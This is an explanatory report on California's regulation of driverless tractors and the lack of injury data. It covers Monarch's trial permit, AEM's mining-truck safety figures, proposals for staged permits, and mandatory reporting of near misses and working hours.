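California's regulators want data before they change the rule, but the rule restricts the work that would produce it. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers, who sat on the advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law".

This is slightly overstated. Cal/OSHA can grant more trial permits, and the driverless-tractor company Agtonomy applied for one in January 2025. Katten herself told the Board in 2022 that it might soon be time to consider more permits. Farmers may also be able to run driverless machines in empty fields, but the main question can't be answered from those hours because there is nobody for the machines to detect.

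According to Agri-Pulse, the committee found almost no hard data on injuries from autonomous tractors in California or abroad, mainly because reporting systems don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors. A low injury count could therefore mean that the machines are safe, that few are in use, or that the injuries they cause are recorded as ordinary tractor injuries.

The Board's decision to wait for Monarch's trial made matters worse. Monarch filed notices of 97 layoffs in November 2025, and its permit was due to expire on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. A trial with several makers would have depended less on one start-up.

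### Ways to get better evidence

Data from other states would be the quickest to obtain. Kennedy argued in 2022 that Monarch's trial was not the only source, but operating hours from Midwestern grain fields are a poor substitute for hours among grape pickers. The Yuma Valley in Arizona would be a closer match. Steven Fennimore, a weed scientist at Davis, told the Board that in winter it has the same crops as Salinas in California and is just as full of workers, but that Arizona doesn't regulate autonomous farm machines in this way. If growers there recorded every stop, takeover and injury, and how long the machines worked near crews, California could learn a lot without changing its own rule. The Yuma crews would bear the risk, so they would need at least the warnings and emergency stops that California required of Monarch.

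Driverless mining trucks offer many more hours. AEM told the Board in 2022 that over 900 trucks had covered 90 million miles since 1994 with no "system-related" lost-time injuries. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 4.5 million hours, and the upper bound would be one such injury per 1.5 million hours. But the figure comes from the manufacturers' association, not a mine regulator, and someone had to decide which injuries were related to the system. By 2024, AEM's representative was saying that the same 90 million miles had "not a single reported incident", which is a much stronger claim. A regulator's file on each truck accident would show which version is right. Even then, the record might not apply to vineyards, because a mine can control who enters and train everyone inside, while a vineyard may have a new picking crew every week.

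Staged permits would produce safety evidence from varied fields. Vougioukas had earlier wanted a driver on board, but by 2022 he wanted larger trials because he expected many dangerous situations to appear only after long use in such fields. He thought Monarch's permit was too restrictive, since it covered only two sites and had no criteria for expanding, but he also thought the company's proposed rule was too vague to ensure a minimum level of safety. He suggested a template permit that other companies could use, and a committee that would update the requirements based on the results.

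A permit of this kind could begin with spraying in empty fields, then add mannequins, and then a trained crew with an observer who records misses and takeovers. A fixed number of clean hours shouldn't be enough to pass a stage, since even 500 are weak evidence of safety. The main objection is how long this would take. AEM estimated that the staged approach borrowed from driverless cars could take close to a decade, and Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, warned that young companies can't wait a year or more for permission to earn revenue.

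Mandatory reporting would be cheaper, and it could start before anyone agreed on the rest. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they can reveal a problem sooner. They are also easier to hide, and Monarch's proposal would have given makers a reason to do so, because one close call could halt a tractor's progress and the text Kernazitskas reproduces doesn't define "close call". John Shutske, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other safety experts recommended that machines record near misses automatically. A recorder would still miss a person the sensors never detected, which is one reason to let workers report incidents without fear of retaliation, as a worker advocate requested.

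Incident reports also need to be compared with how much the machines were used. In 2022, Katten cited a federal count of 130 incidents with autonomous road vehicles in ten months, a figure that means little without the distance they drove. California could avoid this problem on farms by requiring each owner of a driverless machine to report its working hours every year, and how many of those hours it spent with people in the field.
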